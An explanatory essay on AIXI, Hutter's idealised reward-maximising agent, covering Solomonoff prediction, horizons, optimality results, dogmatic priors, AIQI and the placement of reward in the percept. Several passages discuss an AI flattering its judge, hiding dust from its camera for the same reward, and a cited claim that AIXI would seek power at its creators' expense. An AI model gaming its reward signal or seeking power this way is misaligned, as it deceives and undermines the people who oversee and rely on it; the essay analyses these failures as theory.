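# AIXI and goals defined over percepts

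## What is AIXI, and what is it made of?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that acts in a world it does not know and tries to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which the agent uses to predict what will happen, with decision theory, which it uses to choose actions based on those predictions. The reward is a number in the agent's input, so AIXI's goal concerns what it perceives and only indirectly the state of the world. Much of the later criticism of AIXI starts from this fact.

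Nobody can run AIXI, because it assumes unlimited computation and no program calculates its actions exactly. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argues that even unlimited computation would not make artificial intelligence trivial. Perfect chess would become easy, because a machine could search every line of play. Driving a car or surviving in the wild would still be hard, because nobody has yet stated exactly what problem the computer should solve. He offers AIXI as an exact statement of the problem, one that defines ideal behaviour in an unknown world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* (2018), Bringsjord and Govindarajulu similarly say that models of this sort describe what the field should be constructing and are "far from being a blueprint for a solution".

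### Actions, percepts and histories

One example is a robot that cleans the floors of a flat. It has wheels, a brush, a camera and a radio receiver. Its owner carries a remote control with a single button, which she presses when she is happy with the floor.

The model divides the robot's life into cycles. In each cycle the robot outputs one symbol, its action (a), such as drive forward, turn left or run the brush. It then receives one percept (e), made up of an observation (o) and a reward (r). The observation is the camera picture. The reward is the number from the receiver, 1 if the owner pressed the button during that cycle and 0 if she did not. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter uses the example of a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain. Its reward combines the condition of its battery and body with praise or punishment from a teacher.

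The history (h) is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. "Run the brush if the last picture shows dirt, otherwise drive forward" is a policy, though a poor one, because it ignores everything the camera recorded earlier. The environment is whatever produces the next percept from the history and the latest action. For the robot, this includes the rooms, the owner and her cat, and also the camera and the radio link, because they too affect what arrives at the input.

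AIXI keeps its whole history of actions and percepts. Most work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward, instead assumes that a current "state" summarises everything relevant about the past. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), does not assume this because it would restrict the worlds the agent can cope with. He considers a lifetime of about 2<sup>32</sup> cycles and about 2<sup>65536</sup> possible combinations of action and percept, so inputs hardly ever recur. Even if the robot takes identical pictures of the hallway on Monday and Tuesday, they belong to different histories, and the dirt it saw behind the sofa on Monday may still matter.

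The agent tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, not just the next one. Hutter's example is chess, where a reward may come only at the end of a won game. A cleaning robot that maximised only its next reward would have no reason to cross a clean hallway to reach a dirty kitchen.

### Worlds as programs

So far, "environment" has meant only "whatever comes back". To reason about all possible environments at once, Hutter needs a common form for them, which he takes from the theory of computation.

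In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that is still the standard definition of a computer. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what the head does next. Some Turing machines, called universal, can imitate any other Turing machine when given the right string of bits on their tape. That string is a program. Computer scientists widely accept that a Turing machine can calculate anything a fixed step-by-step procedure can.

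If the flat follows rules that a computer could follow, a program can simulate it. A crude program might store a floor plan with every dirty tile marked. When it receives the action "run the brush", it erases the mark under the robot, computes the camera's picture from that spot, applies some rule for when the owner presses her button, and outputs the picture and the number together. A much longer program might track every hair of the cat. Both programs turn actions into percepts, which is all an environment has to do in this model. Since programs are finite strings of bits, one universal machine and a list of all such strings cover every computable world.

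In Hutter's construction, the agent and the environment are two Turing machines that share two tapes. One tape carries actions to the environment and the other carries percepts to the agent, and neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access. The private tapes are an idealisation, because a real environment can physically affect the hardware an agent runs on.

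The model can handle chance. If the cat wanders in at random, one can write a separate program for each pattern of visits, so Hutter treats a noisy world as a mixture of deterministic ones. The more important assumption is that the world is computable. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* that if a Turing machine can simulate every physical process with finite resources, then the model covers every physically possible world. They describe this conjecture about Turing machines as widely but not universally accepted, and cite the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that consciousness may require physics that no computer can reproduce.

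### Solomonoff's method of prediction

The robot does not know which program generates its percepts. Solomonoff had dealt with a simpler version of this problem, in which there are no actions and the task is only to predict what comes next in a sequence, given its beginning.

Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), describe a man who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 and expects the next to be 4. But the numbers he has seen also fit 1 followed by the primes, which would make the next house 5. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the evidence, while Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest. Solomonoff combined the two by keeping every program whose output agrees with the data and giving a program of length n bits the weight 2<sup>−n</sup>, so each additional bit halves the weight.

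The number 2<sup>−n</sup> is less arbitrary than it looks. Feed a universal machine with coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of n bits is exactly 2<sup>−n</sup>. The total weight behind a string x is then the probability that a machine running on random bits begins its output with x:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the universal machine, ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and x* stands for any output that starts with x. The sum runs over minimal programs only, so appending unused bits to a program doesn't increase a hypothesis's weight. The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is ξ(x1)/ξ(x).

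*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) uses a row of ten zeros as its example. The table adds a third program to the paper's two rival programs. The program lengths are invented, since the real ones depend on the machine.

| Program | Length | Weight | After 0000000000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 for ever | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | still fits; next bit 0 |
| Print ten zeros, then 1 for ever | 16 bits | 1/65,536 | still fits; next bit 1 |
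| Print 0 and 1 in turn | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | out since the second bit |

The two remaining programs have weights in the ratio 64 to 1. If no other programs existed, the method would give another zero a probability of 64/65, or about 98.5 per cent. If the eleventh bit were 1 instead, the first program would be ruled out and the second would have all the weight. A full calculation would include the infinitely many other programs that print ten zeros.

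Some of those programs print the ten zeros and then nothing more, so the weights of x0 and x1 can add up to less than the weight of x. This makes ξ a semimeasure rather than a proper probability distribution. One can rescale it or, as Neth notes, interpret the missing weight as the probability that the sequence ends.

One reason to trust this predictor is that it makes few bad predictions when a short program prints the sequence. Suppose the sequence is an endless row of zeros. The 10-bit program prints it, so ξ gives every stretch of it a weight of at least 2<sup>−10</sup>. That weight cannot exceed the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to each bit in the stretch. Each time the predictor gives the true next bit a probability below one half, the product shrinks by more than half. Ten such predictions would take it below 2<sup>−10</sup>, so the predictor can make at most nine,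 however long the sequence runs.

In 1978 Solomonoff proved a more general result for sequences with real randomness. If some computable distribution μ generates the data, the expected sum of the squared differences between ξ's predictions and μ's is finite. The bound on this sum grows with the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Hutter concludes that sequence prediction has a universal solution if we ignore limits on computation.

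Neth is not persuaded. How simple a program is depends on the machine that runs it. If the machine's basic instructions include "ten zeros, then ones", the second program in the table becomes the short one, and the prediction flips. Defenders reply that the predictions of different machines converge as data accumulate. They also reply to the complaint that nobody can compute ξ by saying that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that defenders cannot use both replies together, because the computable approximations do not always converge.

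This seems a real dilemma for anyone who wants a working method of inference, but it is less damaging to AIXI, which gives up computability from the start. AIXI still depends on the choice of machine, and this is worse for an agent than for a passive predictor, which can recover from a bad start. The 2025 paper *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* restates the result that AIXI never comes to act well under some choices of the weights.

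### From prediction to an agent

AIXI applies Solomonoff's method to the robot. The programs now read actions and print percepts. A program remains a candidate as long as it turns the robot's past actions into exactly the percepts the robot received. The universal mixture, again written ξ, is the weighted sum of all the environments, with more weight on simpler ones. It serves as AIXI's belief about its world.

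Suppose the robot has run its brush over dirt three times and received a reward of 1 each time. Both "reward follows whenever the brush runs" and "reward follows when the brush runs over dirt" fit this history. The first is presumably the shorter program, so it carries more weight. Then the robot brushes a clean tile and receives 0, which eliminates the first program. AIXI needs no learning procedure beyond this elimination. In each cycle it takes the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards under the mixture.

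Nobody has to tell such a robot about floors, dirt or owners, but it begins with almost no knowledge of them. Hutter compares it to the young of higher animals, only more extreme. He remarks that it would run out of battery without a teacher at the beginning.

### The history of the model and its present use

Solomonoff published his method in 1964. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), he tried it there on three kinds of problem, including grammar inference. Hutter's paper of April 2000 extended the method from prediction to action. A footnote in it explains that the model's name is "AIξ", which is pronounced "aixi" and written AIXI. The paper uses y for the action and x for the percept, and "credit" where later work uses "reward". Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) gave the full mathematical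 treatment, and in 2024 he published a textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, with David Quarel and Elliot Catt.

AIXI is still used as a reference point. To discuss machines far beyond human ability, Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score as a scale. It averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score, so it marks the upper end of a continuum, above both human-level AI and superintelligence.

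One should not make too much of this result, because AIXI's score is the upper bound more or less by definition. The score uses the same environments and the same kind of weights that AIXI uses in its planning. Shane Legg and Hutter also both co-wrote the paper. They and their colleagues concede that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on any particular benchmark, and that theory of this kind has not been the main driver of recent progress in AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build an engine.

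Theorists also continue to build variants of AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI in the standard way, as the best policy under the mixture ξ, and then presents an agent that predicts its future returns directly, without a model of the environment. AIXI appeals to AI safety researchers for a different reason, which is that its definition leaves little open. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as "a clean and nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence". The same paper suggests that AIXI's drive for reward would arguably lead it to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose. Researchers can at least write down the assumptions behind such a claim about AIXI and try to prove it, whereas for most AI systems it remains a matter of judgement.

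## How does AIXI choose an action, and in what sense is it the best choice?

AIXI takes the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards under the universal mixture ξ. Hutter derives the formula for this choice in three steps. He first assumes that the agent knows exactly how its environment works, then that it knows only the probability of each percept, and finally that it knows neither. The first two steps restate ordinary decision theory, and Hutter himself says they are unremarkable.

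### A known environment

Suppose the cleaning robot has a correct program for its flat, and nothing in the flat happens by chance. The robot can run the program on any sequence of actions and read off the rewards. If m is the robot's last cycle, the value of a policy from cycle k onwards is the sum of rewards r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>. The best policy has the largest sum from cycle 1.

Suppose the robot stands on a clean tile with two dirty tiles ahead. It has four cycles left, can only drive forward or run its brush, and receives 1 each time it brushes a dirty tile. There are sixteen possible sequences of actions, and the robot can test them all on the program. Forward, brush, forward, brush earns 2, while every other sequence earns 1 or nothing. The same method works for any finite number of actions, percepts and cycles. Hutter points out that assuming complete knowledge makes the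 problem trivial.

### Known probabilities

Now suppose the cat leaves dirt in either the kitchen or the bathroom each morning, with equal probability. The robot does not know which room is dirty, but it knows the distribution μ, which gives the probability of each possible next percept after any history and action. It should now maximise the expected sum of rewards.

A fixed list of actions is no longer the best kind of plan, because the robot can react to what it sees. Suppose it has two cycles, one to look through the kitchen door and one to brush a room, and it earns 1 for brushing the dirty one. If it had to settle on a room before looking, it would expect 0.5. If it looks first and then decides, it is certain to earn 1. The formula therefore has to place each choice of action after the percepts that precede it:

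$$V(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \mu(e \mid h a)\,\bigl[\,r + V(hae)\,\bigr]$$

V(h) is the highest expected sum of rewards the agent can still achieve after history h. The percept e contains the reward r, and hae is the history h with action a and percept e added. The value is 0 after cycle m, so one can calculate the earlier values by working backwards from there.

The calculation forms a tree. At each of the agent's moves, the calculation takes the value of the best branch, and at each of the environment's moves, it takes the average value of the branches, weighted by their probabilities. The classic method for chess uses a similar tree but assumes that the opponent always finds the strongest reply. An agent that averages can also take advantage of an opponent who plays badly.

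Hutter calls the agent that follows this rule AIμ. No policy has a higher expected reward in environment μ, so AIμ is the natural benchmark for an agent that does not know μ.

### The universal mixture in place of μ

The last step is to put ξ where μ was. If one also writes out the recursion cycle by cycle, the whole definition of AIXI fits on one line:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,[\,r_k + \cdots + r_m\,] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1 \ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

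The formula is easiest to read from the right. For one complete list of actions and percepts up to cycle m, in which everything before cycle k has already happened, the last sum adds the weights of all programs q that produce exactly those percepts when given those actions. The sum therefore excludes programs that do not fit the past.

The square brackets contain the rewards that the agent would still receive in this future. Multiplying them by the weight makes more probable futures count more.

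AIXI then evaluates the alternating sums and maxima from the last cycle, m, back to the present. For each history that could lead up to cycle m, it averages over the last percept for each possible last action and keeps the best action. It then does the same for cycle m − 1, and so on. The "arg max" at the front returns the best action rather than its value.

To be probabilities, the weights would have to be divided by the total weight of all programs that fit the past. Hutter leaves out this step because the divisor is the same for every action, so it doesn't change which action is best.

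Even if AIXI didn't have to consider infinitely many programs, the calculation would be infeasible for long lifetimes. With two possible actions and two possible percepts per cycle, there are 64 possible futures over three cycles and about a trillion over twenty.

The formula ranks futures only by the rewards in the bracket. It has no separate term for curiosity, survival or clean floors.

As in Solomonoff's setting, the predictions of ξ converge to those of a computable μ, which is a good reason to expect ξ to be an adequate substitute for μ. But they converge only for the actions the agent takes, so ξ can remain wrong forever about actions the agent never tries.

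### An example with two programs

Suppose only two programs fit the robot's history, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each weight by their total gives the posterior weights (each program's probability given the history), which are 0.8 for the shorter program and 0.2 for the longer. The owner has replaced her button with a dial, so rewards can now take any value between 0 and 1.

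Action A is to brush the hallway, which gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs. Action B is to brush the balcony, which gives a reward of 0.2 under the shorter program and 1 under the longer. If the robot chooses B once, it learns from the reward which program is true.

With one step left, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. With more steps left, B is also useful because it shows the robot which program is true, which A doesn't. The robot can then choose A under the shorter program and B under the longer one, so before it finds out, it expects 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 for each later step.

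| Steps left | Value of A first | Value of B first | AIXI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 | A |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | A |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.56 | B |
| 4 | 2.06 | 2.16 | B |

Each entry assumes that the robot makes the best choices afterwards. Trying the balcony brings an immediate loss of 0.14 and an expected gain of 0.1 in every later step, so two later steps are enough to make up for the loss.

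Exploration thus follows from the formula. Many practical learning programs occasionally choose a random action so that they do not overlook something better. AIXI does not need such a rule in this example, because it gives up some reward now to gain information when it expects that information to bring a larger reward later.

How much AIXI explores depends heavily on the weights. If the second program had 8 bits instead of 5, its posterior weight would drop from 0.2 to about 0.03, and the robot would need at least twenty remaining steps for the balcony to be worth trying. The percepts and rewards are the same in both cases. Only the program's length differs, and that length depends on the universal machine.

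### How far ahead the agent looks

In the example, the action the robot chooses also depends on how many steps it has left. Hutter calls this number the horizon and considers it the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. If the owner knows how long the robot will run, m should be its last cycle. Usually she doesn't know, partly because she will keep a good robot longer than a bad one.

If the robot in the example considered only its next h rewards in each cycle, with h = 2, it would compare 1.00 with 0.96 every morning and always brush the hallway, even if it lived for a thousand cycles.

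The usual alternative is to discount the future. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ is a number below 1. One can read γ as the chance of surviving each cycle. In the example, the balcony is worth trying if γ exceeds roughly 0.58.

Discounting rewards by a factor γ at each step gives AIXI an effective horizon rather than a sharp one. *A Model-Free Universal AI* defines this as the number of steps after which all remaining rewards together can change the value by no more than some small amount. For γ = 0.99 and a threshold of one per cent, it is 459 steps. Hutter objects that any choice of γ brings an arbitrary time scale into a model that is supposed to have no parameters.

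He considers discounts that let the horizon grow with the agent's age, and remarks that people of age k do not usually plan for more than the next k years. In 2003 he preferred to weight the reward of cycle k by 2<sup>−K(k)</sup>, where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number k. The horizon then grows faster than any computable function.

Dropping the horizon altogether leads to trouble. In Hutter's example, √l consecutive days of work entitle the agent to l days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. An agent with 110 days to live works for 10 days and then takes 100 off. Working in short stints, with two days of work for every four of holiday, would earn it only a little over 70. An agent that lives for ever can always improve its plan by working longer before the holiday starts, so it never stops working and its total reward is 0. Even AIμ makes this mistake, although it knows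 the rule. ("Immortal agents are lazy" is Hutter's heading for the passage, an odd description of an agent that works without end.)

Later work mostly avoids the problem by assumption. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) requires a discount whose sum over all cycles is finite, which guarantees that an optimal policy exists. It also rescales values so that 0 means no reward in any cycle and 1 means full reward in every cycle.

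### Can one agent be best in every environment?

AIXI maximises expected reward under ξ by definition, but this doesn't guarantee that it does well in the actual environment μ. In 2000, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could solve problems or learn significantly faster, measured in cycles. He was encouraged by the results on prediction, where a predictor that uses ξ does nearly as well in the long run as one that knows μ. But an example in the same paper rules out a result of this form for agents.

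The example has two environments. In one, a first action of 0 leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and a first action of 1 leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In the other, the actions have the opposite effects. The agent gets one attempt and has no evidence about which environment it is in. Whichever action it picks, it gets no reward in one of the environments, where AIμ would get the full reward.

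No other agent could avoid this, so the example does not count against AIXI in particular. It does show that no agent is guaranteed to do nearly as well as it would have if it had known its environment from the start.

Agents can also learn slowly without making any irreversible mistake. Suppose one action out of about a million always earns 1 and the rest earn 0. Twenty bits are enough to name the right action. A predictor that faces a binary sequence with a 20-bit program makes fewer than twenty bad predictions, because it sees the correct symbol after each one. An agent that receives a reward of 0 learns only that this one action was wrong, so it may need a million attempts. In an environment of complexity K, an agent can thus make about 2<sup>K</sup> errors, compared with about K for a predictor.

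Hutter therefore looked for weaker standards. One of them counts wrong decisions instead of lost rewards, so a wrong turn into hell counts as a single error. An agent meets this standard if the share of its decisions that are wrong tends to zero. Hutter claimed that AIXI would do so in every environment "of relevance", but he did not prove this or define relevance. According to Leike and Hutter, Laurent Orseau later showed that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

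Hutter proved that AIXI meets another standard, called Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments contains all computable ones.

If a robot only ever spins on the spot, any supposedly superior rival must choose a different action after some history. A program can reproduce the history up to their first difference, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent spins next and 0 forever if it doesn't. The spinning robot does better than its rival in this environment, so the rival is not at least as good in every environment. The environment is contrived, but it is computable, and the definition counts contrived environments the same as any others.

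### The choice of universal machine

What remains is AIXI's maximal Legg–Hutter score. It depends on the weights of the environments, and the weights depend on the universal machine.

In both of his early papers, Hutter mentions AIXI's dependence on the choice of machine only in passing. In 2000 he wrote that the model "(slightly)" depends on it. That is a fair description of prediction, where changing the machine lengthens every program by at most a fixed number of bits and adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that nothing similar can hold for AIXI, and they call their results "entirely negative".

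Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, starts from any computable policy, which can again be spinning on the spot. They define an environment, here called the dogma, that behaves exactly as the original mixture ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever. Their new mixture gives the dogma a weight of 1/2 and the original ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε > 0 can be arbitrarily small. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new mixture is also universal.

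With ε = 0.01, the dogma has about 99 per cent of the total weight. While the robot spins, the dogma and the original mixture give the same probability to every percept, so their relative weights don't change. If the robot stops spinning, it expects 0 with a probability of about 99 per cent and at most 1 otherwise, so stopping is worth less than 0.01. As long as further spinning is worth more than 0.01 under the original mixture, the robot keeps spinning and never finds out whether it could have earned 0.9 in the kitchen.

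The same construction can make AIXI worse than chance at simple tasks. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3. That is enough to keep a dogmatic AIXI following the policy, even though random guessing would earn 1/2. AIXI avoids this problem only if its horizon is a single step, in which case hell lies beyond the horizon and doesn't affect its choice.

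This requires only a small bias. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine needs only about −log<sub>2</sub> ε extra bits to run any program of the original machine, which is about seven bits for ε = 0.01. Seven extra bits would cause a predictor to make only a handful more errors, but they can determine how AIXI acts for its whole lifetime.

A second construction removes all of AIXI's preferences. The new machine uses the first m bits of each program, where m is the agent's lifetime, to scramble the agent's actions. Since the mixture gives equal weight to every combination of these bits, the percepts it predicts no longer depend on what the agent does. All policies are then equally good, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. This machine is easier to dismiss because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and Leike and Hutter themselves call it unnatural.

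These results affect what it means to say that AIXI has a goal. Two robots with the same owner, flat and dial can both maximise expected reward exactly as the formula prescribes, yet one cleans the kitchen while the other spins in the hallway, because their different universal machines lead them to expect reward from different actions. Leike and Hutter prove that, for agents with a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some universal mixture, as long as the agent has followed that policy so far.

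An agent can therefore behave in any way and still maximise expected reward under some universal mixture. An observer could not tell whether the spinning robot valued spinning or valued reward and expected hell if it stopped. Any claim about what AIXI would do to obtain reward must therefore assume something about the prior, even if the assumption is unstated.

### Replies

One could object that nobody would choose such a machine unless they wanted AIXI to fail, and Leike and Hutter agree that both of their machines should count as unnatural. But it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that his method gives no stable ranking.

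One could instead pick an ordinary reference machine and admit only machines that can simulate it, and that it can simulate, with a short prefix. This doesn't settle which reference machine to pick, and it may not exclude the dogmatic machine, since neither prefix has to be very long for a policy as simple as spinning on the spot.

This reply is still somewhat persuasive. The theorems show that universality alone does not guarantee that AIXI would behave well, but they do not show that it would behave badly on an ordinary machine.

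Another reply is to accept that optimality is relative to a prior. Hutter compares AIXI to the standard Bayesian treatment of slot machines with unknown odds. Statisticians assume that all odds are equally likely beforehand and call the resulting strategy optimal, although it depends on this assumption. AIXI might be optimal by construction in the same way. However, an agent playing slot machines usually learns enough that different reasonable priors lead to similar play, whereas a dogmatic agent may never collect the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter accept that optimality is relative and conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of universal Turing machine.

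Stronger results hold for narrower classes of environments. Hutter showed that if some policy's average reward approaches the best possible in every environment in a class, then so does that of an agent built like AIXI with a mixture over only that class. This condition holds for the class of worlds where the current state captures everything relevant about the past and the agent can always return to any state. A flat without stairs might be one of these worlds. The condition fails for the class of all computable environments because it includes the heaven and hell environments, where a wrong first action can permanently leave the agent with low reward.

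AIXI also learns to predict correctly how much reward its own policy will bring. The dogmatic robot will therefore be right about the value of spinning but wrong about the value of doing anything else.

A more direct remedy is to make the agent explore more than the formula recommends. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and its shortfall from the optimal value, averaged over time, tends to zero for any choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is the right standard. BayesExp has to take exploratory actions to which it assigns a high probability of being harmful or dangerous. The standard also compares the agent only with the best that is still possible after its history so far. A robot that has driven off the balcony therefore meets it fully, since no policy could do better from that point.

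### AIQI

AIQI, the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, has a stronger guarantee. It predicts, without planning, the discounted sum of rewards over the next H steps for each available action, assuming it will keep behaving as it does now. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted sum, but with a small probability τ it acts at random.

AIQI predicts with a weighted mixture, as AIXI does, but it mixes rules for predicting returns instead of programs that model worlds. The robot learns how good an action was only H steps later, so AIQI enters past returns into its record at intervals of at least H steps and uses a separate predictor for each position in the interval.

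The central theorem states that AIQI is "strong asymptotically ε-optimal". This means that, with probability 1, the gap between the best achievable value and AIQI's own value eventually settles at ε or below, where ε can be arbitrarily small. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the theorem requires a return horizon of 66 steps and at most one random action per thousand cycles on average. The paper cites an earlier result by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can meet this standard for any ε below 1/4.

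The theorem's one substantial condition, a "grain of truth", is that the mixture contains the rule that correctly predicts AIQI's returns in the true environment. This condition is circular because those returns depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on the mixture.

The paper avoids this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that may themselves consult it. The paper must also assume that the true environment can be estimated with this oracle. AIXI needs neither the oracle nor this assumption, because its mixture covers only the environment and not its own future choices.

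If the condition holds, the prior can delay AIQI but cannot mislead it forever. For example, if the spinning robot stops once by accident and its next percept is anything other than the blank picture and zero reward that the dogma predicts, the dogma's weight immediately drops to zero. The robot is then free to clean the kitchen.

But if the dogma is true, the same accident sends the robot to hell. AIQI would also eventually enter any trap that remained a single action away. Its guarantee would still hold because, like BayesExp's, it compares values only from the present history onwards. Under the theorem, the prior has no permanent influence because the agent tries everything, and whether that is an improvement depends on how many mistakes in its world are irreversible.

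AIQI is also worse than AIXI at learning from a record of another agent's actions. When optimal behaviour in a class of environments can be learned from such a record, AIXI with a mixture over that class learns it. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that AIQI can fail to, since it may judge each action by how well the other agent did afterwards, even if AIQI itself could have done better after the same action.

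### Approximations that a computer can run

AIXI is incomputable. For a finite horizon, a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but Hutter notes that one never knows whether it has settled yet. His computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will lead to. AIXItl admits a program only if it has found a proof, of limited length, that the program never overestimates, and in each cycle it takes the action with the highest estimate. The time per cycle is of the order of t × 2<sup>l</sup>, so even programs of 100 bits would slow it down by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>. MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published in 2011, is far less general than AIXItl but runs on ordinary computers. It replaces the mixture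 over all programs with a mixture over models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent ones, and it samples possible futures at random instead of searching them all. It learned to play noughts and crosses, a very small form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only part of the maze.

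## Why did Hutter put the reward inside the percept, and what does that leave out?

Hutter put the reward in the percept so that people could steer the agent without first defining what they want. The drawback is that AIXI values only the reward numbers it receives. If two worlds would give it the same percepts whatever it did, it cannot prefer one to the other, even if the flat is clean in one and filthy in the other.

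### Where the goal sits

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines with initially symmetric roles. As he remarks, the symmetry breaks only when he splits the environment's output into an observation and a reward and gives one machine the task of maximising the reward. In his notation, the reward is a function of the percept alone.

In the model, only the environment's private work tape could record which tiles are dirty, and the robot cannot read that tape. No part of the robot contains the goal "clean floor". The reward may depend on the dirt, but only through a chain of events in the environment, in which the owner looks at the floor, forms an opinion and presses her button.

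AIXI also has no other variable that could represent the floor. In the standard theory of sequential decisions, a designer can assign rewards to states of the world, such as 10 for "kitchen clean". Hutter keeps that theory's equations but replaces the state with the complete history. No history contains the entry "kitchen clean", and the nearest entries are a picture of a clean kitchen and a reward of 1.

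### Hutter's reasons

Hutter expects the agent's environment to eventually be people, and he writes that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". A reward lets people dictate this with one number per cycle. He adds that this one-way arrangement doesn't stop the agent from becoming more intelligent than the people who reward it. Those people may learn from the agent too, but only the agent has to learn.

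Another reason is that designers rarely know enough to specify the goal directly. In 2000, Hutter wrote that AI systems should be useful to humans, but that except in special cases we know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance. To build "keep the floor clean" into the robot, its designer would need a definition of floors and dirt, and a way for the robot to find them in a world it has not yet learned to predict. None of the programs in AIXI's mixture has a part labelled "floor". The owner with her button needs no definition, because she only has to recognise a clean floor when she sees one.

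In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compare reward with two other ways of giving an agent a goal. A designer could build the goal into the agent, but then each agent would have only one goal. She could explain the goal in words, but this assumes that the agent already understands language, and explanations do not work well even on dogs and cats. (The point about language is weaker now that machines follow written instructions, though AIXI starts without any language.) A reward needs only the convention that more is better. The agent's goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it always maximises reward, but flexible in the broad sense that anything can cause the reward, just as a trainer can use the same treats to teach a dog many tricks.

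Their example is a game with two coins. In each cycle the player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, and "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. The environment tosses the coins and pays out. Someone who wanted to reward wrong guesses instead would change the environment and leave the agent as it was.

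Hutter holds that every AI problem can take this form. His 2000 paper works through prediction, strategic games, learning from examples and function minimisation. He includes cutting production costs, inventing materials and producing nice paintings for a human judge in the last category. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, is a little more guarded, writing that "seemingly" any goal-directed problem fits.

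The claim is plausible, but a problem fits the form only when combined with something that scores it. In chess the rules determine who has won, so a program can compute the score from the board. With a painting, a judge's verdict is used in place of the goal, and an agent might improve the verdict by flattering the judge instead of painting better. Cleaning a flat for an owner with a button is more like painting, because the score again depends on a person's judgment.

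### Two worlds with the same percepts

Suppose that two programs, q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub>, return the same percepts for every possible sequence of actions. For any list of actions and percepts, either both programs match it or neither does. Since AIXI's formula adds up the weights of all matching programs, these two enter it only as the sum

$$2^{-\ell(q_1)} + 2^{-\ell(q_2)}$$

and the same rewards multiply both. One could delete q<sub>1</sub> and give its weight to q<sub>2</sub>, and every value in the calculation would stay the same. AIXI's choice cannot depend on which of the two programs is true.

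Hutter proves a closely related theorem for AIμ, the agent that knows the true probabilities. AIμ can be defined through probabilities of programs or through probabilities of percepts, where the probability of a series of percepts is the total probability of the programs that produce it. Both definitions give the same actions. The agent could therefore replace the programs with a table that lists the probability of each percept after each history, even though the table would not describe a world.

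Suppose the owner is abroad and judges the bedroom floor by the robot's camera picture. The robot runs its brush, the picture shows a clean floor, and she presses the button. Two programs fit this history. In the 20-bit program, the brush removes the dust. In the 23-bit program, the brush grinds the dust too fine for the camera to show. These invented lengths give the clean bedroom a posterior weight of 8/9 and the dirty one 1/9. AIXI would make the same decisions if the weights were reversed, because both programs return the same pictures and rewards whatever the robot does next.

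More knowledge would not change this. Suppose the robot has two brushes, and in every program that fits its history, the stiff brush removes dust and the soft brush grinds it. Both brushes lead to the same picture and the same reward. The robot then has no doubt about what each brush does, but the brushes still have equal value. If the soft brush finishes one cycle earlier and leaves time to earn another reward, AIXI uses it.

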